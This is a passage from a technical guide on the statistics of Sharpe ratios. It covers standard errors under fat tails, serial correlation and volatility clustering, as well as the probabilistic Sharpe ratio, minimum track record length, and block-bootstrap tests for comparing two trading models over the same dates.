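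Less frequent data increase the standard error, especially when the ratio is high. For an annual ratio of 5, the standard error is 40% larger with monthly returns than with daily ones, but for an annual ratio of 1 it is only 2% larger. When returns depend on earlier returns, daily and monthly data can also give different ratios.

### Corrections for more realistic returns

Market returns are neither normal nor independent. The table shows how much each departure from these assumptions raises the standard error of a daily strategy's Sharpe ratio, compared with the formula above. The sizes of the departures are illustrative, except for volatility clustering, which matches estimates for a US share fund.

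| Departure | Assumed size | Increase at an annual ratio of 1 | Increase at an annual ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness and fat tails | Skewness −0.5, kurtosis 10 | 2% | 4% |
| Serial correlation | 0.05 between neighbouring days | 5% | 5% |
| Volatility clustering | US large-company fund, 2019–2026 | 5% | 17% |

The increases don't simply add up. Volatility clustering itself produces fat tails, for example, so part of that effect appears in two rows.

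**Skewness and fat tails.** Skewness, γ₃, is negative when the extreme losses are larger than the extreme gains. Kurtosis, γ₄, measures how often extreme returns occur, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. López de Prado, in *The Sharp Razor*, gives a formula that Elmar Mertens derived in 2002, which can be written as

variance of the ratio = [1 − γ₃S + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × S²] / N.

When skewness is zero and kurtosis is 3, this formula reduces to the earlier one. Negative skewness raises the variance because the errors in the mean and the volatility then reinforce each other. For example, if a strategy makes small, steady gains and occasionally crashes, and the test window contains no crash, the estimated mean will be too high and the estimated volatility too low. Both errors raise the ratio.

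For daily data the correction is small because S is small. A monthly ratio is about 4.6 times the daily one, so the correction matters much more for funds that report monthly. López de Prado gives the example of a fund with 24 monthly returns that average 3.6% and have a standard deviation of 7.9%. Its monthly ratio is 0.458 and its annual ratio is 1.59. With normal returns, the monthly ratio would have a standard error of 0.22 and the 95% interval for the annual ratio would run from 0.1 to 3.1. But the fund's skewness is −2.4 and its kurtosis is 10.2, which raise the standard error to 0.34 and widen the interval to between −0.7 and 3.9.

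The correction can change which of two records looks better. López de Prado compares hedge-fund indices over about 11 years from 2000. The relative-value index, which covers funds that bet on price gaps between related securities, had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.63. The macro index, which covers funds that bet on broad economic trends, had a ratio of 1.32. After the correction, their standard errors are 0.56 and 0.30, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.70 for relative value and 0.82 for macro.

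**Serial correlation.** Lo's multiplier, given in an earlier section, annualises a ratio when returns depend on earlier returns. The 65% overstatement Lo found for a hedge fund requires strong dependence. If the correlation between monthly returns is 0.5 at one month, 0.25 at two months, and keeps halving after that, multiplying by the usual √12 overstates the annual ratio by 63%. Such correlations are plausible for funds that own rarely traded assets, whose reported prices lag behind the market. Daily returns on portfolios of heavily traded stocks or futures are usually much less correlated.

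Serial correlation also affects the standard error. López de Prado's slides describe Mertens's formula as valid for serially correlated returns too, but this can't be right in general, because positive correlation makes the average itself less certain. The 2026 formula from López de Prado and colleagues allows for this. According to the transcription in skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, the variance is

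[a − b × γ₃S + c × ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × S²] / N

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring returns, a = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), b = (1 + ρ + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) and c = (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). All three equal 1 when ρ is zero. In the example of the 24-month fund, a correlation of 0.2 gives a = 1.5 and a monthly standard error of 0.38.

For a daily strategy, the a term accounts for nearly all of the variance, so the standard error grows by a factor of about √a if the researcher annualises with √252. Over a full year, Lo's multiplier is close to √252 / √a. Using it gives a lower annual ratio and cancels the √a in the standard error, which returns to about 1/√T. The ratio is the same number of standard errors from zero with either multiplier. Lowering the ratio while keeping the larger standard error would be a mistake.

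The estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 1/√N, or 0.06 for a year of daily returns, so a one-year test can't reliably detect the correlation of 0.05 in the table.

**Volatility clustering.** Large market movements tend to follow other large movements. The standard description is the GARCH(1,1) model, in which the variance on day t is

σₜ² = ω + α × eₜ₋₁² + β × σₜ₋₁²

where eₜ₋₁ is the unexpected part of the previous day's return. A high β means that a turbulent period fades slowly. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derived an explicit formula for the error of the Sharpe ratio under this model.

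Volatility clustering makes the average level of volatility harder to estimate, because even a long record contains only a few separate turbulent periods. It doesn't affect the precision of the estimated mean if returns are uncorrelated. V-Lab's *Stratified Largecap Index Etf GARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026) fits a GARCH model to a fund of large US companies and estimates α at 0.1426 and β at 0.8190. With these values, a constant mean and normally distributed surprises, the 1 + S²/2 in the simple formula becomes about 1 + 24S².

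The volatility term is thus almost 50 times as large as before. But for an annual ratio of 1, the daily S² is 0.004, so the standard error is just 5% larger than the simple formula gives. At an annual ratio of 4, it would be about 56% larger.

This calculation also requires the returns to have a finite fourth moment, so their kurtosis must settle at some value as the record gets longer. With V-Lab's estimates, that condition fails if the daily surprises have a kurtosis above about 4.7. A t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom has only moderately fat tails, but its kurtosis is 5. KUST Review, a magazine of Khalifa University, reports that Porcu and his co-authors concluded that the usual normal approximation needs correcting when tails are light and can fail completely when they are heavy.

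The approximation can also fail when changes in volatility fade too slowly. *Estimation errors of the Sharpe ratio for long-memory stochastic volatility models* (2006) studies returns whose volatility depends on events in the distant past. For such returns, the error in the Sharpe ratio shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, and in very long records the error in the estimated volatility contributes more to it than the error in the estimated mean.

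Both results matter less for weak strategies than for strong ones, because an error in volatility changes the ratio in proportion to S. If the true ratio is zero, the error has almost no effect. In large samples, fat tails and volatility clustering therefore have little effect on a test of whether a strategy has any edge. Serial correlation has a larger effect because it affects the estimate of the mean.

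**Small-sample bias.** The measured ratio is also slightly too high on average, because underestimating volatility raises the ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With normal returns, the overstatement is about 3/(4N) of the true ratio, or 0.3% for 252 daily returns and 3% for 24 monthly ones. For a true ratio of 1 and 252 daily returns, the overstatement is 0.003, which is negligible compared with the standard error of 1.

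Using logarithmic returns causes a larger bias in the other direction. Sparago (2026), in *UMVUE analysis of two performance evaluation ratios*, derives unbiased estimators of the Sharpe ratio and stresses that those based on logarithmic returns need a correction for variance. The average logarithmic return is lower than the average ordinary return by about half the variance. Dividing by the volatility makes the annual ratio too low by about half the annual volatility, or 0.10 for a strategy with 20% volatility. This bias is small compared with the sampling error over one year, but it is systematic, so it could distort a comparison between papers that use different kinds of return.

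### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, combined the measured ratio and its uncertainty into one number, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. The researcher first chooses a benchmark S*, often zero. With Ŝ as the measured ratio per period, the formula is

PSR(S*) = Φ[(Ŝ − S*) × √(N − 1) / √(1 − γ₃Ŝ + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × Ŝ²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expression inside the square brackets is the number of standard errors between the measured ratio and the benchmark.

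For the 24-month fund and a benchmark of zero, the square root in the denominator is √2.60 = 1.61. The ratio is 0.458 × √23 / 1.61 = 1.36 standard errors above zero, so the probabilistic Sharpe ratio is 0.913. A researcher who requires 0.95 would reject the fund, but would have accepted it if its returns had been normally distributed, because the probabilistic Sharpe ratio would then have been 0.982.

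The newer version of the formula instead gives the fund a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of 0.966 in the example that skills.sh reproduces from López de Prado and colleagues' guide *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, even though the example adds a serial correlation of 0.2. The result differs because the newer version calculates the standard error as if the true ratio equaled the benchmark. When the benchmark is zero, every term with skewness or kurtosis disappears, and the standard error is √(1.5 / 24) = 0.25.

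This is the usual way to build a hypothesis test, and it works well with a long record, but 24 months is short for such skewed returns. If a worthless strategy of this kind avoids a crash, its measured mean will be too high and its measured volatility too low, so high ratios will be more common than the normal approximation implies. The value of 0.966 is therefore probably too favourable. If the verdict on a fund depends on which of two reasonable formulas is used, a longer record is needed to judge it.

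With a benchmark of zero, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio is one minus a p-value. A value of 0.966 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero would score lower than the fund did about 96.6% of the time, not that the fund has a 96.6% chance of having an edge.

The formula also assumes that no other strategies were tested. The deflated Sharpe ratio, covered in a later section, accounts for other attempts by raising the benchmark.

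### Minimum track record length

A researcher can also turn the question round and ask how long a record must be for a given ratio to count as evidence. Solving the formula for the number of returns gives the minimum track record length:

1 + [1 − γ₃Ŝ + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × Ŝ²] × [z / (Ŝ − S*)]²

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a one-sided test.

Suppose a strategy has normal daily returns and a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 2, and we want to test whether its true ratio exceeds 1. Dividing both figures by √252 gives daily ratios of 0.126 and 0.063, which differ by 0.063. The first bracket is 1.008, and the second is 1.645 / 0.063 = 26.1, or 682 when squared. The minimum track record is therefore about 688 days, or 2.7 years.

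The next table gives some of López de Prado's results, in years. The last column is for monthly returns with a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

| Measured annual ratio and benchmark | Daily, normal | Monthly, normal | Monthly, non-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 against 1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 2 against 1.5 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 19.7 |
| 5 against 4.5 | 11.4 | 22.2 | 49.1 |

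The bottom row is the most extreme example of the objection about data frequency. Monthly data double the length of the record required for a ratio of 5, and skewness and fat tails double it again. Bailey and López de Prado therefore advise reporting skewed, fat-tailed returns at the highest frequency at which they are still independent.

For daily data, the minimum in years is roughly 2.7 divided by the square of the gap between the measured ratio and the benchmark. A gap of 0.5 needs about 11 years of data, and a gap of 0.1 needs about 270. These figures apply to comparing one strategy with a fixed benchmark. Comparing two models on the same dates can take much less data, because some of the same luck affects both.

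If the true ratio is 2, the minimum record of 2.7 years will show that it exceeds 1 only about half the time, because the measured ratio is as likely to be below 2 as above it. To succeed 80% of the time, the researcher needs a record of about 6.2 years divided by the square of the gap between the true ratio and the threshold. The gap here is 1, so the record must be just over six years long.

### When the true ratio changes

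All these formulas assume that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is constant throughout the test. A strategy that earned all its profit in the first two years of a ten-year test can have the same Sharpe ratio and probabilistic Sharpe ratio as one that earned steadily for all ten years.

Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio* describes a measure that Traver and Rodriguez Dominguez proposed to separate the two. It calculates the Sharpe ratio over moving windows of, for example, 36 months, then divides the average of those ratios by their standard deviation, after adjusting for the overlap between windows. Because the windows overlap, they provide little independent evidence. An 18-year record contains only six non-overlapping 36-month windows.

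A large study of US stocks shows how much the true ratio can change. In *PanelGP*, Ruglioni and Filipovic (2026) used 137 characteristics of each S&P 500 company to predict its stock's return and risk. They re-estimated their model every year on the previous 30 years of data and tested it from 1995 to 2024. Their main portfolio, the tangency portfolio, has the weights that would give the highest Sharpe ratio if the forecasts were correct. Its annual ratio over the whole period was 1.90 before trading costs, averaged over five random seeds.

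The table splits the test period into two 15-year halves. IPCA is an established model in which a company's exposure to common risks depends linearly on its characteristics, and one version adds an intercept. The fixed models were trained only on data up to 1989 and validated on data from 1990 to 1994.

| Model | Training | 1995–2009 | 2010–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanelGP | Fixed | 2.31 | 0.74 |
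| PanelGP | Updated yearly | 2.62 | 1.16 |
| IPCA | Fixed | 1.22 | 0.38 |
| IPCA | Updated yearly | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| IPCA with intercept | Fixed | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| IPCA with intercept | Updated yearly | 2.40 | 1.04 |

Ruglioni and Filipovic put the standard error for each half at about 0.26 or larger, which agrees with 1/√15. At a ratio of 2.62 with monthly returns, the formula for normal returns gives 0.29. The updated PanelGP model's ratio fell by 1.46 between the halves. That is more than three and a half times the difference's standard error of about 0.4, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain it.

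Outdated training data can't be the whole explanation, because the models that learned from new data every year also did worse. The period wasn't bad for shares in general either, since the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500 rose from 0.34 to 0.93. Ruglioni and Filipovic connect the decline with earlier research, which found that company characteristics became less useful for predicting returns after the early 2000s. All six ratios fell, but they aren't independent evidence, because the models traded the same stocks in the same months.

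For the whole 30 years, the formula gives the updated PanelGP model a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.3. This is a reasonable range for its average ratio over the period, but its ratio for the second half was 1.16, well below the range. An investor in 2010 using only the first half would have calculated an interval of about 2.0 to 3.2, and the ratio over the next 15 years was even further below that.

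## Telling two models apart on the same dates

Two models tested on the same dates share much of their luck. If both mostly hold the same stocks, an unforeseeable fall in the market lowers both Sharpe ratios, and its effect largely cancels in the difference between them. A paired comparison tests that difference directly, so it can tell apart models that seem indistinguishable when each ratio is judged separately.

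### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Suppose model A has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and model B has one of 1.0, over the same four years of daily returns. Each ratio has a standard error of about 0.5. If the models' daily returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.22. The difference of 0.5 is then 2.2 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.03. It is significant at the 5% level even though the models' 95% intervals, 0.5 to 2.5 and 0.0 to 2.0, overlap heavily.

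The overlap rule is too strict even for unrelated models. If each ratio has a standard error of e, their 95% intervals separate only when the ratios differ by more than 3.92e. But the difference between two independent ratios has a standard error of √2 × e, so a gap of 2.77e is significant at the 5% level. If the two ratios have a correlation of 0.9, a gap of 0.88e is enough, less than a quarter of what the overlap rule requires. The difference can therefore be significant even when the intervals overlap, although it is always significant when they don't.

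### The standard error of the difference

The variance of the difference between two Sharpe ratios is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If returns are normal and independent across periods, a per-period ratio S measured over N periods has a variance of (1 + S²/2)/N, as in the previous section. The 1 comes from error in the mean and the S²/2 from error in the volatility. If the two models' returns have correlation ρ, the errors in their means also have correlation ρ, and the errors in their volatilities have correlation ρ². The covariance of the two ratios is therefore (ρ + ρ²S₁S₂/2)/N.

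Putting these together and converting to annual ratios S₁ and S₂, with n returns a year for T years, gives

variance of the difference = [2(1 − ρ) + (S₁² + S₂² − 2ρ²S₁S₂)/(2n)] / T.

The term 2(1 − ρ) comes from the errors in the two means. If both models are scaled to a volatility of 1, a position that buys the first and shorts the second has an average annual return of S₁ − S₂ and a variance of 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ). The more alike the two models' trades are, the less this position fluctuates, and the easier it is to see whether it makes money.

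The other term comes from the errors in the two volatilities. In the example it is 0.0016, compared with 0.2 for the first term. It matters only when the models are nearly identical, their ratios are very high or the returns are monthly.

O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, writes the same variance in terms of the sum and difference of the two ratios. He also shows that the measured correlation can be used in place of the true one when the record is long. With a correlation of 0.9 and 252 daily returns, the measured correlation has a standard error of 0.012, and an error of that size changes the standard error of the difference by only about 6%. But a reader who has only a table of Sharpe ratios can't do this calculation, because the table doesn't give the correlation.

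### How many years a comparison needs

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of samples, the true gap Δ must be a further 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. If the small volatility term is left out, then

Δ = 2.80 × √[2(1 − ρ)/T], so T = 7.84 × 2(1 − ρ)/Δ².

The table gives the number of years needed for different true gaps and correlations.

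| True difference in annual ratio | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 784 | 314 | 157 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 196 | 78 | 39 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 87 | 35 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 31 | 13 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 saves as much time as roughly tripling the true gap. Two versions of one network that differ in a single layer might be that highly correlated. A neural network and a decision-tree model with different signals probably would not be, even if they trade the same stocks.

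For a test of fixed length, the first formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true gap the test would detect 80% of the time. The median test length in Zhang's audit of language-model trading papers is one year. At that length, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.25 at 0.9 and 0.40 at 0.99. Most differences between neighbouring rows of a results table are much smaller than 1.25.

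O'Connor gives an example with monthly data. A fund has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.52, its benchmark has a ratio of 0.35, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8. The test has a 32% chance of detecting the difference after 30 years and a 78% chance after 100 years. Daily data would not help, for the same reason that they barely help with a single ratio.

A test with little power also exaggerates the differences it finds. If the true gap is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.9, the gap measured over one year is significant only if it exceeds 0.88. Any significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true gap more than fourfold.

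### From a normal formula to a block bootstrap

In 1981, J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie published the first widely used test for comparing two Sharpe ratios. They assumed independent returns from a joint normal distribution and tested the difference between the ratios, multiplied by both volatilities. According to O'Connor, their paper gives the wrong variance for this statistic, wrongly claims that it is more powerful than the plain difference, and wrongly states that the test's power is always low and hardly depends on the correlation.

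Christoph Memmel corrected the first two errors in a 2003 note, and the variance formula above follows from his. John Opdyke corrected the third in 2007 by showing that the test can have high power when the correlation is high.

Memmel's formula still requires independent, normally distributed returns. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, explained that it fails when returns have fat tails, skewness or serial correlation, which affect it in the same ways as they affect the simple formula for a single ratio. In most such cases the calculated standard error is too small, so the test gives false positives.

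One remedy is a robust standard error, which adds the covariances between nearby dates, as the Diebold-Mariano test does. But it still finds too many false differences in short records. Ledoit and Wolf therefore proposed a studentised block bootstrap, which builds artificial histories from the actual returns:

1. Calculate the measured difference d and its robust standard error, se.
2. Join the end of the record to its beginning, so that the dates form a circle.
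3. Draw blocks of b consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until the new history is as long as the original. Keep both models' returns from each date together.
4. Calculate the difference d* in this history, and its own standard error se*.
5. Record |d* − d| / se*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times, and let q be the value that 95% of the results do not exceed.
7. The 95% interval is d ± q × se. If it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

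Keeping the two returns from each date together preserves the correlation between the models, and keeping neighbouring dates together preserves most of the dependence over time. "Studentised" refers to the division by se* in step 5, which lets q rise above the usual 1.96 when the standard error is unreliable. To get a p-value, the researcher counts the results at least as large as |d| / se, adds one, and divides by the number of repetitions plus one.

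Short blocks break up the dependence, while long ones leave too few separate blocks to draw from. To choose the block length b, Ledoit and Wolf fit a time-series model to the two return series and simulate at least 1,000 records from it, treating the measured difference d as the true one. For each record, they calculate an interval with each candidate block length. They keep the length whose intervals contain d closest to 95% of the time. For 120 monthly returns, they suggest trying lengths from 1 to 10. For daily data, they suggest using a GARCH model to simulate the records.

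Many researchers instead fix the block length and repeat the comparison at other lengths as a check. *Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization for Multi-Asset ETFs* (2026) reports 48 paired comparisons at average block lengths of 10, 20 and 40.

To compare the tests, Ledoit and Wolf simulated 5,000 pairs of return series for each type of return. Each series had 120 observations, and the two series in a pair had equal true Sharpe ratios. A correct test at the 5% level should therefore find a difference in 5% of the pairs. The table shows how often each test found one.

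| Simulated returns | Memmel's test | Robust standard error | Bootstrap of single dates | Block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 5.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Fat tails | 10.7% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Volatility clustering | 7.2% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Clustering and fat tails | 7.4% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Serial correlation of 0.2 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Serial correlation and fat tails | 14.5% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 5.1% |

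The block bootstrap is the only method that stays close to 5% throughout. But the figure of 10.7% for fat tails overstates the problem for most daily strategies. The simulated returns in that row had a mean and a volatility of 1, so the true ratio was 1 per period, or about 3.5 a year for monthly returns and 16 a year for daily ones. As the previous section showed, fat tails would barely affect the standard error at an annual ratio of 1 with daily data, but serial correlation would still matter.

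The choice of test can greatly change the p-value for a difference between two Sharpe ratios. When Ledoit and Wolf compared two Fidelity mutual funds over the ten years to 2003, Memmel's test gave a p-value of 0.039 and the block bootstrap gave 0.092. For two hedge funds with more serial correlation, the p-values were 0.010 and 0.294.

Simpler versions of the bootstrap remain common. *Squeezed Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025) uses the middle 95% of the resampled differences as the interval, without dividing by a standard error (studentising). Two of the competing portfolio methods had significantly lower Sharpe ratios than the reference method by this test, and the others did not differ significantly from it. Ledoit and Wolf point out that a bootstrap without studentising is no more accurate than the ordinary normal approximation.

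### Average returns are a different question

Some papers use a paired t-test on the models' returns to check whether one model earned more on average. Either this test or a Sharpe ratio test can detect a difference when the other does not.

Suppose model B takes the same positions as model A, but 1.5 times as large. If A earns 10% a year above cash with 10% volatility, B earns 15% with 15% volatility, and both Sharpe ratios are 1. The daily difference between their returns is half of A's return above cash, so it has a mean of 5% a year and a volatility of 5%. After five years, the t-statistic for this difference is √5 = 2.24, which is significant even though the two models' forecasts are identical.

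If both models earn 10% a year, with volatilities of 10% and 20%, the t-test shows no difference because their mean returns are equal. But their Sharpe ratios are 1 and 0.5, and with ten years of data and a correlation of 0.9 between their returns, that gap is about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

Dividing each model's returns by its volatility before the t-test removes most of the disagreement between the t-test and the paired Sharpe ratio test. The remaining difference comes from error in the volatility estimates.

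*Dynamic Conditional SKEPTIC* (2025) reports a block-bootstrap test of Sharpe ratios and an F-test of portfolio variances, which compares only volatility. The usual F-test assumes two independent samples, so it ignores the correlation between portfolios held on the same dates. Like the overlap rule, it can therefore miss real differences.

### What recent comparisons found

In *Macro Economists in the Machine* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a language model read seven economic indicators each week and adjusted a portfolio of 15 exchange-traded funds, most of them linked to commodities. A fixed rule used the same indicators and the same portfolio calculations. One version of the language model (the "hawkish" agent) had instructions to give more weight to concerns about inflation, another to concerns about growth, and a third combined the two.

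Over 124 weeks from October 2023 to February 2026, the hawkish agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the rule. Wang and colleagues give the difference as 0.044 in their abstract and 0.0415 in their bootstrap results, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.092 and a p-value of 0.067. They describe this as significant at the 10% level, but the p-values appear to be one-sided, because a difference of −0.0037 in the same table has a p-value of 0.769. A two-sided test of the hawkish agent would give about 0.13.

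The interval is narrow for less than two and a half years of data. The standard error of a single Sharpe ratio over that time is about 0.65, while the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.027 for the difference. By the normal formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.999 between the two portfolios' returns, which is plausible because both portfolios start from the same base weights. Even so, the minimum detectable effect is 0.076, nearly twice the measured gap of 0.0415. If the true gap were the same as the measured one, a test with 80% power would need about eight years of data.

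Wang and colleagues did not subtract the return on cash. This inflates both ratios but hardly affects the gap between them, because the two portfolios have almost the same volatility. With cash at 4.5%, subtracting its return would add only about 0.002 to the gap. They say that their strongest results are no longer statistically significant after a conservative correction for testing several agents.

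Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta (2026), in *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection*, used much longer records to compare 17 ways of choosing portfolio weights for current members of two US share indices. They recalculated the weights every 21 trading days and deducted trading costs of 0.5% of the value traded. The test is the same for these portfolio rules as for forecasting models.

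The table shows differences in annual Sharpe ratio, with 95% intervals from Ledoit and Wolf's bootstrap. Some rules measure risk by volatility, which counts gains and losses alike, and others by semivolatility, which counts only returns below a threshold. The threshold is the portfolio's own average return, zero or the return on the share index. A risk-parity portfolio spreads risk equally across stocks, and a most-diversified portfolio maximises the stocks' average risk relative to the risk of the whole portfolio.

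| Change in the method | Dow Jones, 16.6 years | Nasdaq-100, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parity: volatility to semivolatility | −0.001 (−0.008 to 0.005) | −0.003 (−0.013 to 0.006) |
| Most diversified: volatility to semivolatility | 0.043 (−0.033 to 0.122) | −0.112 (−0.237 to 0.007) |
| Risk parity: average threshold to index threshold | −0.148 (−0.237 to −0.066) | −0.071 (−0.328 to 0.208) |
| Most diversified: average threshold to index threshold | −0.199 (−0.397 to −0.007) | 0.022 (−0.385 to 0.463) |

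The intervals in the first row are narrow because the two risk-parity portfolios are almost the same. On average, switching from one to the other would mean trading 3% to 4% of the portfolio, counting both purchases and sales. The Dow Jones gap is larger in the fourth row than in the third, but the evidence for it is weaker because the two portfolios in the fourth row moved less closely together. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the risk-parity gap of −0.148 remained significant, with a p-value of 0.006. The p-value was no higher with blocks of 63 or 126 days instead of 21.

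Cesarone and colleagues also compared every portfolio with one that minimises variance. On the Dow Jones data, holding equal amounts of every stock gave a Sharpe ratio 0.275 higher than the minimum-variance portfolio's, with a p-value of 0.066. The volatility version of risk parity had a slightly smaller advantage, 0.266, but that difference was significant at the 5% level before any correction.

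Pairing also removes some of the luck in arbitrary design choices. When Cesarone and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven different starting dates for the monthly trades, some portfolios' ratios moved by up to 0.08 on the Dow Jones data and 0.11 on the Nasdaq data. The starting date affected the semivolatility and volatility versions of the most-diversified portfolio similarly, however. The semivolatility version beat the volatility version for all seven starting dates on the Dow Jones data and lost to it for all seven on the Nasdaq data. This reversal is a reason not to generalise from either set of stocks.

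A long record may not be enough to tell two strategies apart when their returns are not closely correlated. In *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026), an optimised portfolio had a Sharpe ratio 0.37 higher than that of a volatility-controlled mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds over twenty years, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Under the formula for normally distributed returns, this result suggests the correlation between the two portfolios was below about 0.65.

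### Low power in published comparisons

O'Connor argues that researchers routinely use Ledoit and Wolf's test where it has little chance of detecting a difference, then treat the lack of a significant result as a finding. He partly blames the 2008 paper, which doesn't discuss power. The two hedge funds it compares had a correlation of 0.00. He calculates that even if their true annual Sharpe ratios had differed by 1.4, the test would have detected the difference in ten years of data only 16% of the time. With a difference of 3.5, it would have done so 65% of the time.

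O'Connor criticises a 2013 study of 4,322 hedge funds by Benjamin Auer and Frank Schuhmacher, who concluded that only a small fraction of the funds could significantly outperform an index of similar funds. Some of the funds had just over two years of monthly returns. With 25 months and a correlation of 0.8, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.2, so many good funds would have failed the test. O'Connor also criticises a comparison of ethically screened portfolios that used only 15 to 18 months of data and found 2 significant differences out of 24.

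He is right that we can learn little from such results about whether the strategies are equally good. But power also depends on the correlation, as his own formula shows, so he goes too far in saying that small samples automatically have low or moderate power. With three years of daily data, a correlation of 0.99 and a true gap of 0.35, the test would detect the gap about 99% of the time.

He also sees little reason to prefer the complicated bootstrap to a simpler robust standard error in small samples. But in the simulations above with 120 observations, the simpler method found false differences in up to 7.9% of cases, against at most 5.7% for the block bootstrap. Those extra false positives matter even when power is low.

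O'Connor recommends confidence intervals as an alternative to calling a result significant or not. A reader can often reconstruct one from a published p-value, because the standard error is roughly the measured difference divided by the z-value for that p-value. For the equal-weight portfolio above, a two-sided p-value of 0.066 corresponds to z = 1.84. The standard error is 0.275 / 1.84 = 0.15, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.57. This interval includes both zero and a large improvement. Showing that a difference is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, which a later section covers.

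These intervals describe the long-run difference between two models, but an investor may care more about the next year. To allow for luck in the future as well as in the test, O’Connor multiplies the standard error by √(1 + T/H), where T is the length of the test and H is the length of the future period. Suppose one model beat another by 0.5 over five years, with a correlation of 0.9. The standard error is 0.2, so the difference is significant. For the following year, the multiplier is √6, which raises the standard error to 0.49. Even if the models and the market don't change, the apparently better model has about a 15% chance of having the lower Sharpe ratio that year.

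## Which Sharpe ratio a claim is about

A paired test compares two series of returns, so its result applies to the two trained models that produced them. A paper on a new architecture usually makes a broader claim, that other researchers who retrain the architecture will also get better results. Testing that claim takes more than one pair of trained models.

### Four claims from one results table

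Suppose a table gives an average Sharpe ratio of 1.5 for method A and 1.2 for method B, with three seeds each and the same one-year test window. A reader could take it as evidence for any of these claims:

| Claim | What researchers must resample |
|---|---|
| These trained models did better on these dates | Nothing |
| These trained models will do better on other dates | Test dates |
| The training method does better, whatever the seed and dates | Test dates, training data and seeds |
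| The information in the features is worth this much | Test dates, with a separate correction for forecast error |

The claim about these dates is arithmetic, so no standard error applies. If the researchers calculated the returns correctly, A's Sharpe ratio was 0.3 higher than B's.

To predict how the same trained models will do on other dates, researchers keep the models fixed and resample the test dates, for example with a block bootstrap. This suits a firm that trains a model once and then trades with it. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives a similar example from medicine, an instrument that classifies blood cells with one fixed program. He contrasts it with an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail. Its maker has to choose a learning algorithm, because every user will have a different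 filter.

Most machine-learning papers are about training methods. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines a method's true score as its average over test data, training data and random choices such as initial weights. Researchers have to train the model several times to measure how much the training data and random choices affect the score. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends varying as many of these arbitrary choices as possible.

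*QuantCortex* (2026) shows why seeds and dates need separate treatment. It tested one of its models for trading exchange-traded funds with five seeds on the same market data. With country funds, all five runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than a comparison portfolio after costs. With sector funds, one run did better and four did worse. The agreement on country funds suggests that the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed, but all five runs could have benefited from the same lucky dates.

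A walk-forward record is closer to a test of a training method than of a trained model, because a newly trained model trades in each block. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) uses the term "forecasting method" for a model together with its estimation procedure and choice of training data. It gives the example of a large, correct model and a small, slightly wrong one. The large model would forecast better if its parameters were known exactly, but the small one may be the better forecasting method when both have to be estimated from limited data.

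### A variance model for seeds and periods

A simple model shows how much seeds and dates each contribute to the uncertainty. Write the Sharpe ratio of method m, with seed s, in period p as

SRₘₛₚ = μₘ + aₚ + bₘₚ + cₘₛ + dₘₛₚ

where μₘ is the method's long-run average. The other terms are random effects with an average of zero:

- aₚ is the shared period effect, which raises or lowers every model's ratio in that period.
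- bₘₚ is the method-by-period effect, with variance σ²mp. Some periods suit one method better than the other.
- cₘₛ is the seed effect, with variance σ²s. Some training runs produce a better model.
- dₘₛₚ is the seed-by-period effect, with variance σ²sp. A particular run may happen to suit a particular period.

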